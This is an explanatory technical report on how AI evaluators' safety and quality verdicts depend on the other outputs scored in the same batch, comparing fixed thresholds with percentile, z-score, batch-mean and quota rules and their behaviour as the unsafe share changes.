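# Batch dependence: how an AI evaluator's verdict on one output depends on the others scored with it

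## What does it mean to score an AI output relative to other outputs?

Companies that build or run AI systems check the systems' responses for harm, quality or correctness, and they automate much of the checking. An *output* is a response submitted for evaluation. An *evaluator* gives each output a number, the *raw score*. The evaluator may be a classifier, a reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer), a general language model acting as a judge, or a person. A *verdict*, such as safe or unsafe, follows from the score, and the *threshold* is the score at which the verdict changes. Outputs are often evaluated in a *batch*, a set of outputs scored, normalised or judged together. An output's *neighbours* are the other members of its batch.

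Suppose a rule flags any output whose raw risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above the batch average. An output scoring 0.62 is in a batch with four others that score 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.33. The average of all five is 0.30, so the rule flags the output. If the other four instead score 0.72, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.95, the average rises to 0.78 and the output passes, even though its text and raw score are the same. A fixed threshold of 0.50 would have flagged it in both batches.

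*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calls a grader *separable* if its verdict on an item stays the same whatever other items accompany it and wherever it stands among them. The averaging rule lacks this property. In the paper's notation, Y(c) = Y(c′) for every item and any two contexts c and c′, where a context consists of the item's neighbours, their order and the item's own slot. The paper defines the term for items that share a prompt, but the definition fits any batch. A weaker form requires only that the decision stay the same. If the pass mark is three stars, for example, an item's rating can drop from five stars to four without changing the decision.

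### Absolute and relative standards

*Absolute scoring* compares an output's raw score with a standard fixed in advance. *Relative scoring* judges the output by its position among other outputs. Robert Glaser made this distinction for educational testing in a 1963 article in *American Psychologist*. He wrote that criterion-referenced measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality", while norm-referenced measures depend on "a relative standard" (quoted in Fulcher and Svalberg, *Limited aspects of reality*, 2013).

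James Popham recounts in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014) that Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War. The examiners compared each trainee with a norm group of earlier trainees. This worked well for filling a limited number of places with the highest scorers, but badly in the classrooms Glaser turned to later, where a new method of instruction brought nearly every student close to a perfect score and ranking them was no longer useful. Popham gives the example of a spelling test. A student who spells 90% of the words correctly might be at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on how well the norm group spelled. A teacher who wants to know whether the student can spell the words needs the percentage correct, not the percentile.

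A year before the famous article, Glaser and a co-author, Klaus, used machinists to illustrate the alternative. One can list the tasks that an apprentice, a journeyman and a master must each be able to do, and then measure a machinist against the list. The machinist's score is separable because it is, in the passage that Fulcher and Svalberg reproduce, "independent of the performance of others".

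In testing, the terms "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe how people read a score, not the test itself. ASCD makes this point at length, and so does NWEA's *Norm- vs. criterion-referenced in assessment*, which describes a school test whose results teachers read both ways. Likewise, an AI evaluator's risk score of 0.62 is neither absolute nor relative until someone compares it with something.

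The other refinement concerns what counts as a criterion. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, pointed out that Glaser's article combined two ideas, an absolute standard and a description of the behaviour that meets it, and that later researchers gave the two different weights. Fulcher and Svalberg think the term was corrupted when "criterion" eventually came to mean only a cut-off score. Their complaint also applies to AI evaluation, where a threshold of 0.50 is a standard of safety only if somebody can say what outputs above 0.50 do that outputs below it don't.

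*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) describes a case where a fixed threshold gives the wrong verdict. A user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains. One image shows a rail yard from above, and the other shows a view from the track itself. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that reads images and text, put the probability of "unsafe" at 8.5% for the first scene and 26.9% for the second. It correctly ranked the track scene as less safe, but both figures fall below the 50% threshold, so it labelled both scenes safe. The track scene's label is wrong even though it does not depend on how any other scene scored.

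### How neighbours enter the verdict

Neighbours can matter by setting the scale, by setting the cut, or by sitting in the judge's prompt.

The other outputs set the scale when a *normalisation rule* turns raw scores into relative ones, such as ranks, percentiles or distances from the batch average. The threshold may stay fixed ("flag anything above the 80th percentile"), but the number it applies to depends on the whole batch. In the opening example, 0.62 is the highest of five scores in one batch and the lowest of five in the other.

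With a quota or a batch average, the scale is fixed but the threshold changes with the batch. A University of Birmingham text on assessment gives a classroom example in which the top 10% of marks receive an A, the next 30% a B, and so on, so nobody can tell from a mark of 82% alone which grade it earned. Barrios and Barrios tested the averaging rule from the opening example on image-and-text models, flagging every scene whose score exceeded the mean of its batch.

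Adjusting the scores to the batch can produce the same verdicts as adjusting the threshold. For example, subtracting the batch mean from every score and setting the threshold at zero flags the same outputs as keeping the original scores and setting the threshold at the mean. But an operator who adjusts the threshold usually still has the raw scores and can later apply a fixed threshold to them, while an operator who stored only percentiles can't do this.

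When several items share a prompt, an item's neighbours can change its raw score itself. In *in-context batching*, an operator saves money by putting several items into one prompt and asking an AI judge for a verdict on each. The judge writes its verdicts in sequence, so by the twelfth of 25 items, its input includes the other 24 texts and its own eleven earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar had the small open model Qwen3-4B grade a correct student answer about an organism's range of tolerance. It graded the answer correct alone, only partly correct in two random batches, and correct again in a third, each time with a probability of at least 0.85 on the chosen grade. Across five small open models, a new random batch changed 11 to 22% of decisions on two of their three tasks.

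If a verdict depends on the batch because the scale or cutoff changes with it, applying a fixed threshold to the raw scores removes that dependence. It doesn't help when a judge scores the outputs in a shared prompt, because the other outputs have already affected the raw scores. Reordering the batch doesn't change an average, but it may change a judge's verdict. These effects can also combine if an operator judges 25 outputs in one prompt and then converts the scores to percentiles. The other outputs then affect each result twice, first through the raw score and again through the percentile.

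"Batch" can also mean a group of requests that a server processes together. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tests whether this grouping changes a model's refusals. This report does not cover that question, which concerns how hardware and software run the model and involves no comparison between outputs.

### Live batches and reference sets

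An evaluator can score an output against the live batch, meaning whatever outputs arrive together, or against a *reference set*, a stored set of outputs or systems that stays fixed from batch to batch. Norm-referenced testing has long used both kinds of comparison group. According to Learning Subwiki's *Norm-referenced assessment*, the norm may be a cohort taking the test simultaneously or a historical average of past test-takers. Glaser's trainees, for example, were compared with a reference set, whereas students under a grading quota are compared with a live batch.

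Relative scoring can be independent of the batch. If the reference set is fixed, a raw score of 0.62 always has the same percentile, whatever else is in the batch. If the evaluator also reads each output alone, a verdict based on that percentile is separable. Relative scoring becomes batch-dependent when the comparison group changes with the batch.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) estimates which verdicts of AI judges are likely to be wrong. The method collects several warning signs about each verdict, including the judges' uncertainty and the verdict's sensitivity to perturbations. It converts each sign into a percentile within a separate, unlabelled reference split, then combines the percentiles into a risk score between 0 and 1. An item's score therefore does not depend on the other items under evaluation. However, the score is meant to rank items for automatic acceptance or human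 review, and one of the reported measures is the error rate among the lowest-risk half. If an operator accepted the lowest-risk half of every batch, an item's acceptance would again depend on the other items in its batch.

An evaluator can also use fixed constants instead of a stored set. In *SecLens*, Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026) grade whole AI systems on finding security flaws in code. They convert each system's cost into a score by dividing it by a cap of $0.50 per task and subtracting the result from one, so a system that costs $0.10 per task gets 0.8 whatever the other systems cost. They chose fixed caps so that a system's score would not change when the group under evaluation does.

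Someone still has to choose what goes into a reference set, and a percentile means little to a reader who doesn't know what's in it. The example of the spelling student, who is at the 98th percentile of one norm group and the 30th of another, applies to reference sets as much as to batches. Many verdicts may change at once when an operator replaces the set, but the operator knows when this happens and can log and announce it. With a live batch, the standard changes every time without anyone deciding to change it.

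### Why evaluators score relatively

One reason to score outputs relative to one another is that raw scales drift. A second text from the University of Birmingham gives the example of an exam where the top tenth of marks all exceed 80 one year and nobody scores above 75 the next. Under a quota, the top tenth get an A in both years, so an exam set too hard or too easy does less damage. AI evaluators drift too. Barrios and Barrios reworded the instruction to Qwen3.5-2B and found that a badly placed threshold lowered its accuracy by 1.5 to 10.3 points, depending on the wording. On one benchmark of 1,200 scenes, half of them unsafe, moving the threshold to the batch mean raised the same model's accuracy from 69.8 to 76.9% without any labelled examples. Relative scoring assumes that successive batches resemble one another, so if marks fall because the students are weaker, a quota hides the decline.

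Limited review capacity is a simpler reason to score outputs relative to each other. Suppose 2,000 outputs arrive in a day and reviewers can read only 50. They need to decide which to read first, so they can rank the outputs and take the 50 with the highest scores. A fixed threshold might select more or fewer than 50.

Comparing can also be easier than rating for statistical reasons. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe items follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d′ widths apart. A yes/no rule is most accurate when its cutoff is halfway between the centres, where it is right with probability Φ(d′/2), Φ being the standard normal distribution function. Picking the riskier of two items, one safe and one unsafe, depends on the difference between their scores. This difference is centred at d′ and has a width of √2 in the same units, so the pick is right with probability Φ(d′/√2),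 which is always higher. If picking is right 86% of the time, the yes/no rule is right about 78% of the time.

Measured gaps can be even larger. Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88.0% of 600 pairs, while its yes/no answers were 69.8% accurate. The model scored each scene separately, so seeing the two side by side can't explain the difference. Barrios and Barrios attribute about half of it to the misplaced threshold. Much of the rest arises because comparison is an easier task, since picking the riskier of two scenes doesn't require deciding whether either is dangerous.

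### "Is it safe?" and "Is it safer than these?"

A batch with raw risk scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 has the same ranks, percentiles and distances from the batch average as one with scores of 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Any rule that works from those relative scores alone must give both batches the same four verdicts, even though by a fixed standard of 0.50 every output in the first is acceptable and none in the second is. This is true of any normalisation rule of this kind, because it discards the batches' overall level, which is what separates them. Raw scores can be converted to a ranking whenever someone wants one, but the conversion can't be reversed.

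An evaluator that flags every output scoring above its batch's average will always pass at least one, even when all of them are dangerous, because the scores in a batch cannot all exceed their own average. Unless the scores are all equal, it will also flag at least one, even when every output is harmless. Barrios and Barrios tested this rule on batches that contained only unsafe scenes, averaging the scores of two models and using the batch mean as the cutoff. The rule flagged 52.5% of the scenes on one benchmark, 50.9% on a second and 49.2% on a third.

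## How does each normalisation rule tie one verdict to the rest of the batch?

Let s be an output's raw score and n the number of outputs in its batch, including itself. The batch has a lowest score L, a highest score H and a mean m. Its standard deviation σ is the square root of the scores' average squared distance from m. The output's rank r is one more than the number of outputs in the batch that score below it, so the lowest of five outputs has rank 1 and the highest has rank 5.

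The table applies six relative rules and one fixed threshold to an output with a raw risk score of 0.62. In the "low batch", the other four outputs score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. In the "high batch", they score 0.65, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90.

| Rule | Formula | Low batch | High batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | r | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Percentile | (r − 1)/(n − 1) | 100% | 0% |
| Min–max | (s − L)/(H − L) | 1 | 0 |
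| z-score | (s − m)/σ | 1.66 | −1.11 |
| Batch-mean threshold | flag if s > m | flag (m = 0.324) | pass (m = 0.734) |
| Top-k quota, with k = 1 | flag if r > n − k | flag | pass |
| Fixed threshold | flag if s > 0.5 | flag | flag |

The batch-mean threshold and the quota give a verdict directly. Ranks, percentiles, min–max scores and z-scores still need a cut, such as "flag anything above the 80th percentile" or "flag any z-score above 1". Both of these cuts flag the output in the low batch and pass it in the high one. The fixed threshold flags the output in both batches, along with all four of its neighbours in the high batch. A quota of one flags only the output that scores 0.90 in that batch.

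### Variations on the formulas

Each rule has several versions, and in small batches the choice of version can change a verdict. Many statistics packages divide the sum of the squared distances by n − 1 instead of n when they compute σ. The z-score in the low batch is then 1.48 instead of 1.66, so a cutoff of 1.5 flags the output only if σ is computed with n.

Ranks can also be converted to scores in different ways. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026), a paper on search algorithms that test many candidate solutions at once, divides the rank by n and subtracts a half, which gives our output 0.5 in the low batch and −0.3 in the high one. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) calculates (r − 0.5)/n and finds the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. This gives 1.28 in the low batch and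 −1.28 in the high one. Tied outputs each get the average of the values they would have received if ranked separately.

Ties are common when a judge scores from one to five. If four outputs share the top score and the quota is three, something other than the scores has to decide which three pass, perhaps the order of arrival. If all the scores are equal, min–max and z-scores both divide by zero. *Distributional Reward Calibration* gives every output in such a batch a zero, while *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that adds 0.0001 to σ.

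The batch-mean rule predates its use on safety scores. Barrios and Barrios took it from *Batch Calibration* (2023), which deals with language models that sort texts into categories. Such a model may favour one label because of the prompt's wording or examples. To correct this, the method averages the model's score for each label over a batch, subtracts those averages from each text's scores, and chooses the label with the highest remainder. On 13 language tasks, this raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% for Google's PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L, without any labelled data.

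*Batch Calibration* also offers a running version that averages over all the batches so far. The hundredth batch makes up only 1% of that average, so the other outputs in it hardly affect an output's verdict. The verdict still depends on when the output arrives, because the average may change during the run.

An operator can make min–max scores independent of the batch by setting L and H in advance, as Halder and colleagues do with their fixed cap on cost. The drawback is that the scores no longer distinguish between values beyond the same limit. With a cap of $0.50 per task, a system that costs $0.60 and one that costs $6 both score zero.

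### How far can one neighbour move a score?

If one neighbour in a batch of n is replaced, the output's rank changes by at most one, so its percentile changes by at most 1/(n − 1). That is 25 percentage points in a batch of five and about 2 points in a batch of 50. Under a quota, the replacement can change an output's verdict only if that output was the last one flagged or the first one passed. If scores run from 0 to 1, the batch mean changes by at most 1/n.

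Min–max and z-scores can move much further than percentiles. If 1.00 replaces the 0.40 in the low batch, our output's percentile falls from 100% to 75%, its min–max score from 1 to 0.58, and its z-score from 1.66 to 0.54. The new score raises the mean and nearly doubles σ, so the output is closer to the mean and each unit of distance adds less to its z-score.

The effect has no limit when the raw scores are unbounded, as they are for many reward models and for the log-odds that Barrios and Barrios use (the logarithm of the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe"). As one neighbour's score grows, the min–max scores of all the other outputs shrink towards zero and their z-scores all approach −1/√(n − 1), which is −0.5 in a batch of five. A harmless output and a fairly dangerous one then end up with almost the same relative score. Percentiles don't have this problem, because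 a neighbour counts as one place however extreme it is. The bell-curve ranks in *Distributional Reward Calibration* are bounded in the same way, so the highest reward in a group of eight becomes 1.53 however far it leads.

Ranks discard the distances between scores. *F-Eval* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 language models on 15 sets of tasks that used different scales. A common way to combine such results is to rank the models on each set and convert the ranks to z-scores. With 13 models and no ties, the top model on a set always gets 1.60, however small its lead over the runner-up. Sun and colleagues rejected the method for this reason and rescaled the raw scores instead.

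Dividing by σ can also exaggerate small differences. Li and colleagues studied systems that learn to recommend films, books or music from replies on Reddit. One scheme they considered rewards a title by the share of repliers who suggested it, then standardises the rewards within a group of eight generated lists. Suppose one list names a title that 1 of 40 repliers suggested, and the other seven lists earn nothing. The successful list has a reward of 0.025 and a z-score of √7, or about 2.65. If all 40 repliers had suggested the title, the reward would be 1 but the z-score would still be 2.65. Li and colleagues describe this as a worst case, not the typical outcome. The same could happen in a safety filter if seven harmless outputs score 0.010 and an eighth, also harmless, scores 0.012, which gives the eighth a z-score of 2.65.

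### Why z-scores have a ceiling

In a small batch, no output can have a high z-score. Samuelson (1968) proved in *How Deviant Can You Be?* that no member of a set of n can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. Deviations from the mean sum to zero, so if one output is d above the mean, the deviations of the other n − 1 must sum to −d. The squares of those n − 1 deviations total at least d²/(n − 1), so the squared deviations of the whole batch total at least d² + d²/(n − 1), or d²n/(n − 1). By definition they total nσ², where σ is the batch's standard deviation. Therefore d² is at most (n − 1)σ², and d/σ is at most √(n − 1).

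An output reaches the ceiling when all the others in its batch share one score. In a batch of ten the ceiling is exactly 3, so a rule that flags z-scores above 3 never flags anything. In a batch of five the ceiling is 2, and the 1.66 in our example is close to it.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, met the ceiling when they searched more than 45,000 groups of 14 disk drives for drives that behaved differently from the rest of their group. The z-scores stopped abruptly at 3.474 because, when σ is computed with n − 1, the ceiling is (n − 1)/√n, which is 3.474 for n = 14. The team that supplied the data had suspected a physical constraint.

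The highest possible z-score falls further if several members of a group are extreme, because each one adds to σ and so lowers the others' z-scores. Chamness and Traylor show that with k equally extreme members the limit is √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)). In a group of 14 disks, two bad ones cannot score above 2.36, and three cannot score above 1.85. In a batch of 50 AI outputs where five are equally dangerous and the rest are harmless, the limit is 2.97, so a cutoff of 3 flags none of the five, however large the gap between them and the other 45.

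Solving the formula for n gives the minimum batch size for a given cut. For a cut of 3 and up to five equally extreme outputs, it is 51. In an example with five outliers and a cut of 4, Chamness and Traylor report that 55 items are enough, but this appears to be a mistake. Their formula gives 86, and with 55 items the ceiling is only 3.13.

### How much do verdicts vary by chance?

Two batches will differ even if they come from the same population and the evaluator is perfectly stable. Suppose an operator evaluates outputs in random batches of 50 and flags the five riskiest. An output at the 88th percentile of risk should pass, because it is not in the riskiest 10% of the population. But the quota flags it whenever at most four of the other 49 outputs score higher. Each has a 12% chance of scoring higher, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5.9, and the probability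 of four or fewer is about 28%.

Two independent batches disagree if one flags the output and the other passes it. The probability of this is 2 × 0.285 × 0.715, or about 41%. An output at the 90th percentile is close to a coin toss, with a 45% chance of a flag. Further from the cut, verdicts are more stable:

| Percentile of the output in the population | Chance of a flag | Chance that two batches disagree |
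|---|---|---|
| 80th | 2% | 4% |
| 88th | 28% | 41% |
| 90th | 45% | 49% |
| 95th | 90% | 18% |

Most outputs are far from the cut, so the flip rate (the share of items whose verdict differs between two conditions, here two batches) is only about 4.7% over the whole population. Because the quota flags only 10% of outputs, even this low rate means that about 23% of the outputs flagged in one batch would pass in another.

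Larger batches reduce the problem slowly. If a share p of the population scores below an output, its percentile in a random batch has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/(n − 1)). For the output at the 88th percentile, that is 4.6 percentage points in a batch of 50 and 1.5 points in a batch of 500. With batches of 500 and a quota of 50, its chance of being flagged falls to about 7%, and its verdict differs between two batches about 14% of the time. These figures assume that batches are random draws from one population. If the mix of outputs changes between batches, as it does when prevalence changes, the differences are no longer due to chance alone.

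A percentile from a stored reference set of 49 outputs has the same standard error as one from 49 live neighbours, but the error doesn't change when the output is scored again, so an output on the wrong side of the cut stays there. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use stored sets to train language models. For each prompt, they generate responses from the starting model, score them and keep the scores. The reward for any other response to that prompt is the share of stored scores no higher than its own. Storing scores for more responses per prompt improved the trained models, as expected if small sets give noisy percentiles.

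### The case for comparing: unknown changes of scale

The other outputs in a batch are mostly a source of error when the scale is fixed. They become useful when the scale drifts in an unknown way.

Suppose each score s is replaced by φ(s), where φ is a strictly increasing function. Then φ(t) is below φ(s) exactly when t is below s, so each output still has the same number of neighbours below it. Its rank, its percentile and its verdict under a quota therefore don't change. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) replaced raw scores with ranks in a search algorithm for this reason.

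Min–max scores, z-scores and verdicts from the batch-mean threshold are less protected. They stay the same if every score is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount, but other changes can alter them. Take a batch with risk probabilities of 0.01, 0.62, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The mean is 0.636, so the batch-mean rule passes the output that scores 0.62. If the probabilities are converted to log-odds, that output's score becomes 0.49 and the mean becomes 0.33, so the rule flags it. The conversion preserves the order of the outputs, but it stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so the output that scored 0.01 pulls the mean below 0.49.

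*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) reviews the mathematics of scales on which only order has meaning. On such a scale, it is legitimate to take a median but not an arithmetic mean. The output in the example has the second-lowest score on both scales, so a threshold at the batch median would pass it on both.

A rule that looks at only one output's raw score can't have the same protection against rescaling unless it gives every output the same verdict. Suppose scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, and let V(s) be the rule's verdict on an output with raw score s. Protection means that V(φ(s)) = V(s) for every increasing φ that maps this range onto itself. For any two scores a and b, the function φ(s) = s^p, with p = ln b / ln a, is increasing and turns a into b. So V(a) = V(b) for every a and b, which means V is constant.

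For example, raising every score to the power of 6.27 preserves the order of all outputs but turns 0.62 into 0.05. A rule unaffected by that change must treat a score of 0.62 like a score of 0.05. Randomising the verdict doesn't help, because the probability of a flag would then have to be the same for every score. On the log-odds scale, requiring only that the rule be unaffected by adding a constant to every score has the same result, since the right constant can turn any score into any other.

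Scales that include their endpoints are a small exception. An increasing function that maps the range from 0 to 1 onto itself must leave 0 and 1 where they are, so rescaling doesn't affect a rule that flags only outputs scoring exactly 1. Marichal and Mesiar's general result covers this case. Away from the endpoints, rescaling can turn any single score into any other. For a pair of scores, it preserves only whether the first is lower than, equal to or higher than the second. Comparison with one other output is therefore enough to produce a verdict that can vary between outputs but doesn't change under rescaling.

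The other outputs can be live or stored, but the evaluator has to score stored outputs again whenever it changes. Suppose an update to the evaluator squares every score, so an output's 0.62 becomes 0.38. Compared with old scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the output falls from the 100th to the 75th percentile. Rescoring the four stored outputs gives 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which returns the output to the 100th. A theorem in *CurveRL* (2026) includes the same condition. The paper's method weights training problems by how often a model solves them, compared with a reference distribution of success rates. Rescaling the success rates leaves the training update unchanged, provided that the reference distribution is rescaled with them. A rule that uses each success rate alone lacks this property.

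### What the argument does not establish

This is the most general argument for relative scoring, because it requires only that the evaluator preserve order. But it rules out a fixed threshold only if the operator needs protection against every possible rescaling, and real changes may be much smaller than a sixth power. If an operator knows that updates move scores by at most 0.05, a fixed threshold of 0.50 gives a stable verdict to every output that originally scored above 0.55 or below 0.45. Our output at 0.62 is in that group, but a batch-based rule could still reverse its verdict, as the low and high batches show.

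The argument also assumes that one rescaling applies to all the outputs being compared. If each output can have its own rescaling, Marichal and Mesiar show that comparisons between outputs aren't guaranteed to survive either, since one output's score could rise while the other's fell. Evaluators' scales do seem to vary between requests. Barrios and Barrios examined 250 requests, each paired with three safe and three unsafe images. With one threshold at the mean of the whole batch, 14 models had an average balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and on unsafe images) of 69.0%. With a separate threshold for each request, at the mean score of its six images, this rose to 77.2%. To check whether the gain came just from the equal mix of safe and unsafe images, they shuffled images between requests while keeping three of each per group, and accuracy was 70.3%. Most of the gain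 therefore came from comparing images that shared a request, although these may also have shared a category or source. Barrios and Barrios did not test groups in which every image was safe, where the rule would flag some of them anyway.

People also score on individual scales, and normalising their scores does not always help. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, programme chair of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2012, who found that adjusting scores for differences between reviewers was "significantly harmful". Such adjustments can fail when each reviewer scores too few papers to reveal their scale.

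Wang and Shah also argue, against the common view, that scores from unknown scales are useful for more than their order. They consider two items and two reviewers, with each reviewer scoring one item assigned at random. Neither reviewer can rank the items, so a method that relies on rankings can only guess. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is better than guessing in every case, but that a randomised one is. If g is the gap between the two scores, the rule picks the higher-scoring item with probability (1 + w(g))/2, where w is a strictly increasing function such as g/(1 + g).

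Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 0.8 in favour of the better item, and the rule is right with probability 0.72. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7, a gap of 0.4 in favour of the worse one, and the rule is right with probability 0.36. On average, the rule is right 54% of the time. A misleading gap is always smaller than the gap under the opposite assignment, because both reviewers would score the better item higher. The advantage over guessing is slight and its size changes with the reviewers' scales, so the rule is not immune to rescaling in the sense of the proof. But it shows that raw scores contain information that ranks lose, even when nobody knows the scales.

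For safety, the main limitation of a rule that uses only the live batch is that, like a grading quota, it removes real changes in the outputs along with changes of scale. Rescoring stored outputs can separate the two, since their actual risk hasn't changed. Suppose every score in a batch is 0.3 higher than usual. If the stored outputs also score 0.3 higher than before, the scale has moved. If their scores haven't changed, the new outputs are riskier.

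## What happens to relative safety verdicts when the share of unsafe outputs changes?

A batch's *prevalence* is the share of its outputs that are truly unsafe. It can rise when users find a new way to draw out dangerous responses, and fall when a company patches its model. The effect on relative verdicts is easiest to calculate for a quota, since the number of flags stays the same.

### The limits of a quota

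Suppose a quota flags a share q of a batch, and a share π of the batch is unsafe. The share that is both flagged and unsafe can't be larger than the smaller of q and π. *Recall*, the share of unsafe outputs that are flagged, is therefore at most q/π, and *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, is at most π/q. Neither can exceed 100%.

With q = 5%, any evaluator, however accurate, flags 50 outputs in a batch of 1,000. If 200 of the outputs are unsafe, its recall cannot exceed 25%, and it passes at least 150 unsafe outputs. If only 10 are unsafe, its precision cannot exceed 20%, and at least 40 of the outputs it flags are safe.

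*Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), a paper on finding suspicious entries in company accounts, uses the term "budget ceiling" for the limit that a fixed number of reviews puts on recall. An auditor who can read 100 entries from a ledger with 336 anomalies of one type can find at most 30% of them, so a recall of 29% is close to the best possible. The same recall would be poor if the ledger held only 50 anomalies of that type, because 100 reviews would be enough to find them all.

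Real evaluators do not reach these limits. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres two widths apart. The table compares a 5% quota with a fixed threshold. The threshold is set so that both flag the same outputs when 5% of a large batch is unsafe.

| Share unsafe | Quota: recall | Quota: precision | Fixed threshold: share flagged | Fixed threshold: recall | Fixed threshold: precision |
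|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0% | 2.5% | – | 0% |
| 1% | 62% | 12% | 3.0% | 52% | 17% |
| 5% | 52% | 52% | 5.0% | 52% | 52% |
| 20% | 24% | 95% | 12.4% | 52% | 84% |
| 100% | 5% | 100% | 52% | 52% | 100% |

Precision changes with π, the share of unsafe outputs, under both rules. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives precision at a fixed threshold as πT/(πT + (1 − π)F), where T is the recall and F is the *false-positive rate*, the share of safe items that get flagged. The formula assumes that the score distributions of safe and unsafe items each stay the same as the mix changes. Benchmarks usually contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so their precision figures are a poor guide to precision in deployment, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out.

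Under the quota, recall also changes, because the score needed for a flag rises with the share of unsafe outputs. That score, measured in widths above the average safe output, is 1.70 when 1% of the batch is unsafe, 1.95 at 5% and 2.72 at 20%. The evaluator would flag an output that scores 2.3 in the first two batches and pass it in the third.

### Testing the batch mean

The batch-mean threshold has no explicit quota, but it works much like a quota of one half. Barrios and Barrios tested it on fourteen open models that read images and text, with 0.5 to 9.7 billion parameters, using six benchmarks of 159 to 1,500 cases. In each case, the model sees an image and a user's request and must say whether carrying out the request in that situation is safe. The risk score is the log-odds of "unsafe", and the model's direct answer is "unsafe" if the score is above zero.

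To see how much a better threshold could help, Barrios and Barrios used the labels to find the most accurate single threshold for each model. On MSSBench chat, an evenly mixed benchmark of everyday requests with photographs, Qwen3.5-2B's direct answers were 69.8% accurate. The batch mean raised accuracy to 76.9%, and the best threshold reached 79.0%. The batch mean therefore recovered 77% of the threshold error, which is the accuracy gap between the direct answers and the best threshold. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, another small model, it recovered 99%, raising accuracy from 72.8% to 79.0%, compared with 79.1% for the best threshold.

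Barrios and Barrios resampled the benchmarks into batches of 128 cases, or 64 for the small ASIMOV set, to vary the share of unsafe cases. The table gives the median share of the threshold error that the batch mean recovered. It includes only models with an AUROC above 0.70, meaning that they score a random unsafe case higher than a random safe one more than 70% of the time.

| Benchmark | Models included | Recovered at 50% unsafe | Recovered at 10% unsafe |
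|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 9 | 65.9% | 30.8% |
| MSSBench embodied | 3 | 77.8% | 45.4% |
| HoliSafe | 10 | 70.4% | 26.9% |
| VSCBench | 11 | 18.0% | −9.9% |
| MOSSBench+SIUO | 2 | 11.7% | −20.6% |
| ASIMOV | 8 | −8.4% | −16.6% |

A negative figure means the batch mean did worse than the direct answers. Recovery fell on all six benchmarks when unsafe cases became rarer, but the sizes are harder to interpret. Two of the medians come from only two or three models. On VSCBench, the median threshold error across all fourteen models was 1.7 points, so losing a tenth of it hardly matters. On ASIMOV, the rule did harm even in evenly mixed batches, which prevalence can't explain.

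### Why the mean ends up in the wrong place

The two bell curves explain the fall in recovery. If the average safe score is 0 and the average unsafe score is d′, the batch mean is πd′, where π is the unsafe share of the batch. Balanced accuracy weights safe and unsafe items equally, so its best cutoff is d′/2, halfway between the two averages, whatever the value of π. The batch mean equals d′/2 only when half of the batch is unsafe.

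Suppose safe and unsafe scores are separated by d′ = 1.5, close to what LFM2.5-VL-3B's ranking on MSSBench chat implies. In a batch of 1,000 with 500 unsafe outputs, a threshold at the batch's mean score flags 387 of the unsafe outputs and 113 of the safe ones. With only 100 unsafe outputs, it flags 91 of them, a higher recall, but also 396 of the 900 safe ones. Balanced accuracy falls from 77.3% to 73.6%. For LFM2.5-VL-3B itself, Barrios and Barrios measured a fall from 78.7% to 72.8%.

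As unsafe outputs become rarer, the mean falls, but the best cut for overall accuracy rises because a flag should require stronger evidence. The best cut is d′/2 + ln((1 − π)/π)/d′. At 10% unsafe, it is 2.21, while the mean is 0.15. An operator who thinks a missed danger is worse than a false alarm will want a lower cut, but for any fixed weighting of the two errors, the best cut still rises as unsafe outputs become rarer.

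When every scene in a batch is unsafe, the batch mean is in the middle of the unsafe scores, so the average of Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B flagged only about half of the scenes. LFM2.5-VL-3B alone flagged 61.4% on MSSBench chat, 53.4% on VSCBench and 47.8% on ASIMOV. Barrios and Barrios also tried a standard statistical method that estimates the unsafe share from the scores and adjusts for it. Its estimate was 49 to 51% in every batch because they had already subtracted the batch mean from the scores.

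The batch-mean rule works fairly well when batches are balanced. Across fourteen models and five benchmarks, most of which were close to half unsafe, it raised balanced accuracy by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 1.1 for a threshold fitted on 100 labelled cases. It lowered balanced accuracy by more than a point in 13 of the 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and in ten of those the model was already poor at ranking outputs.

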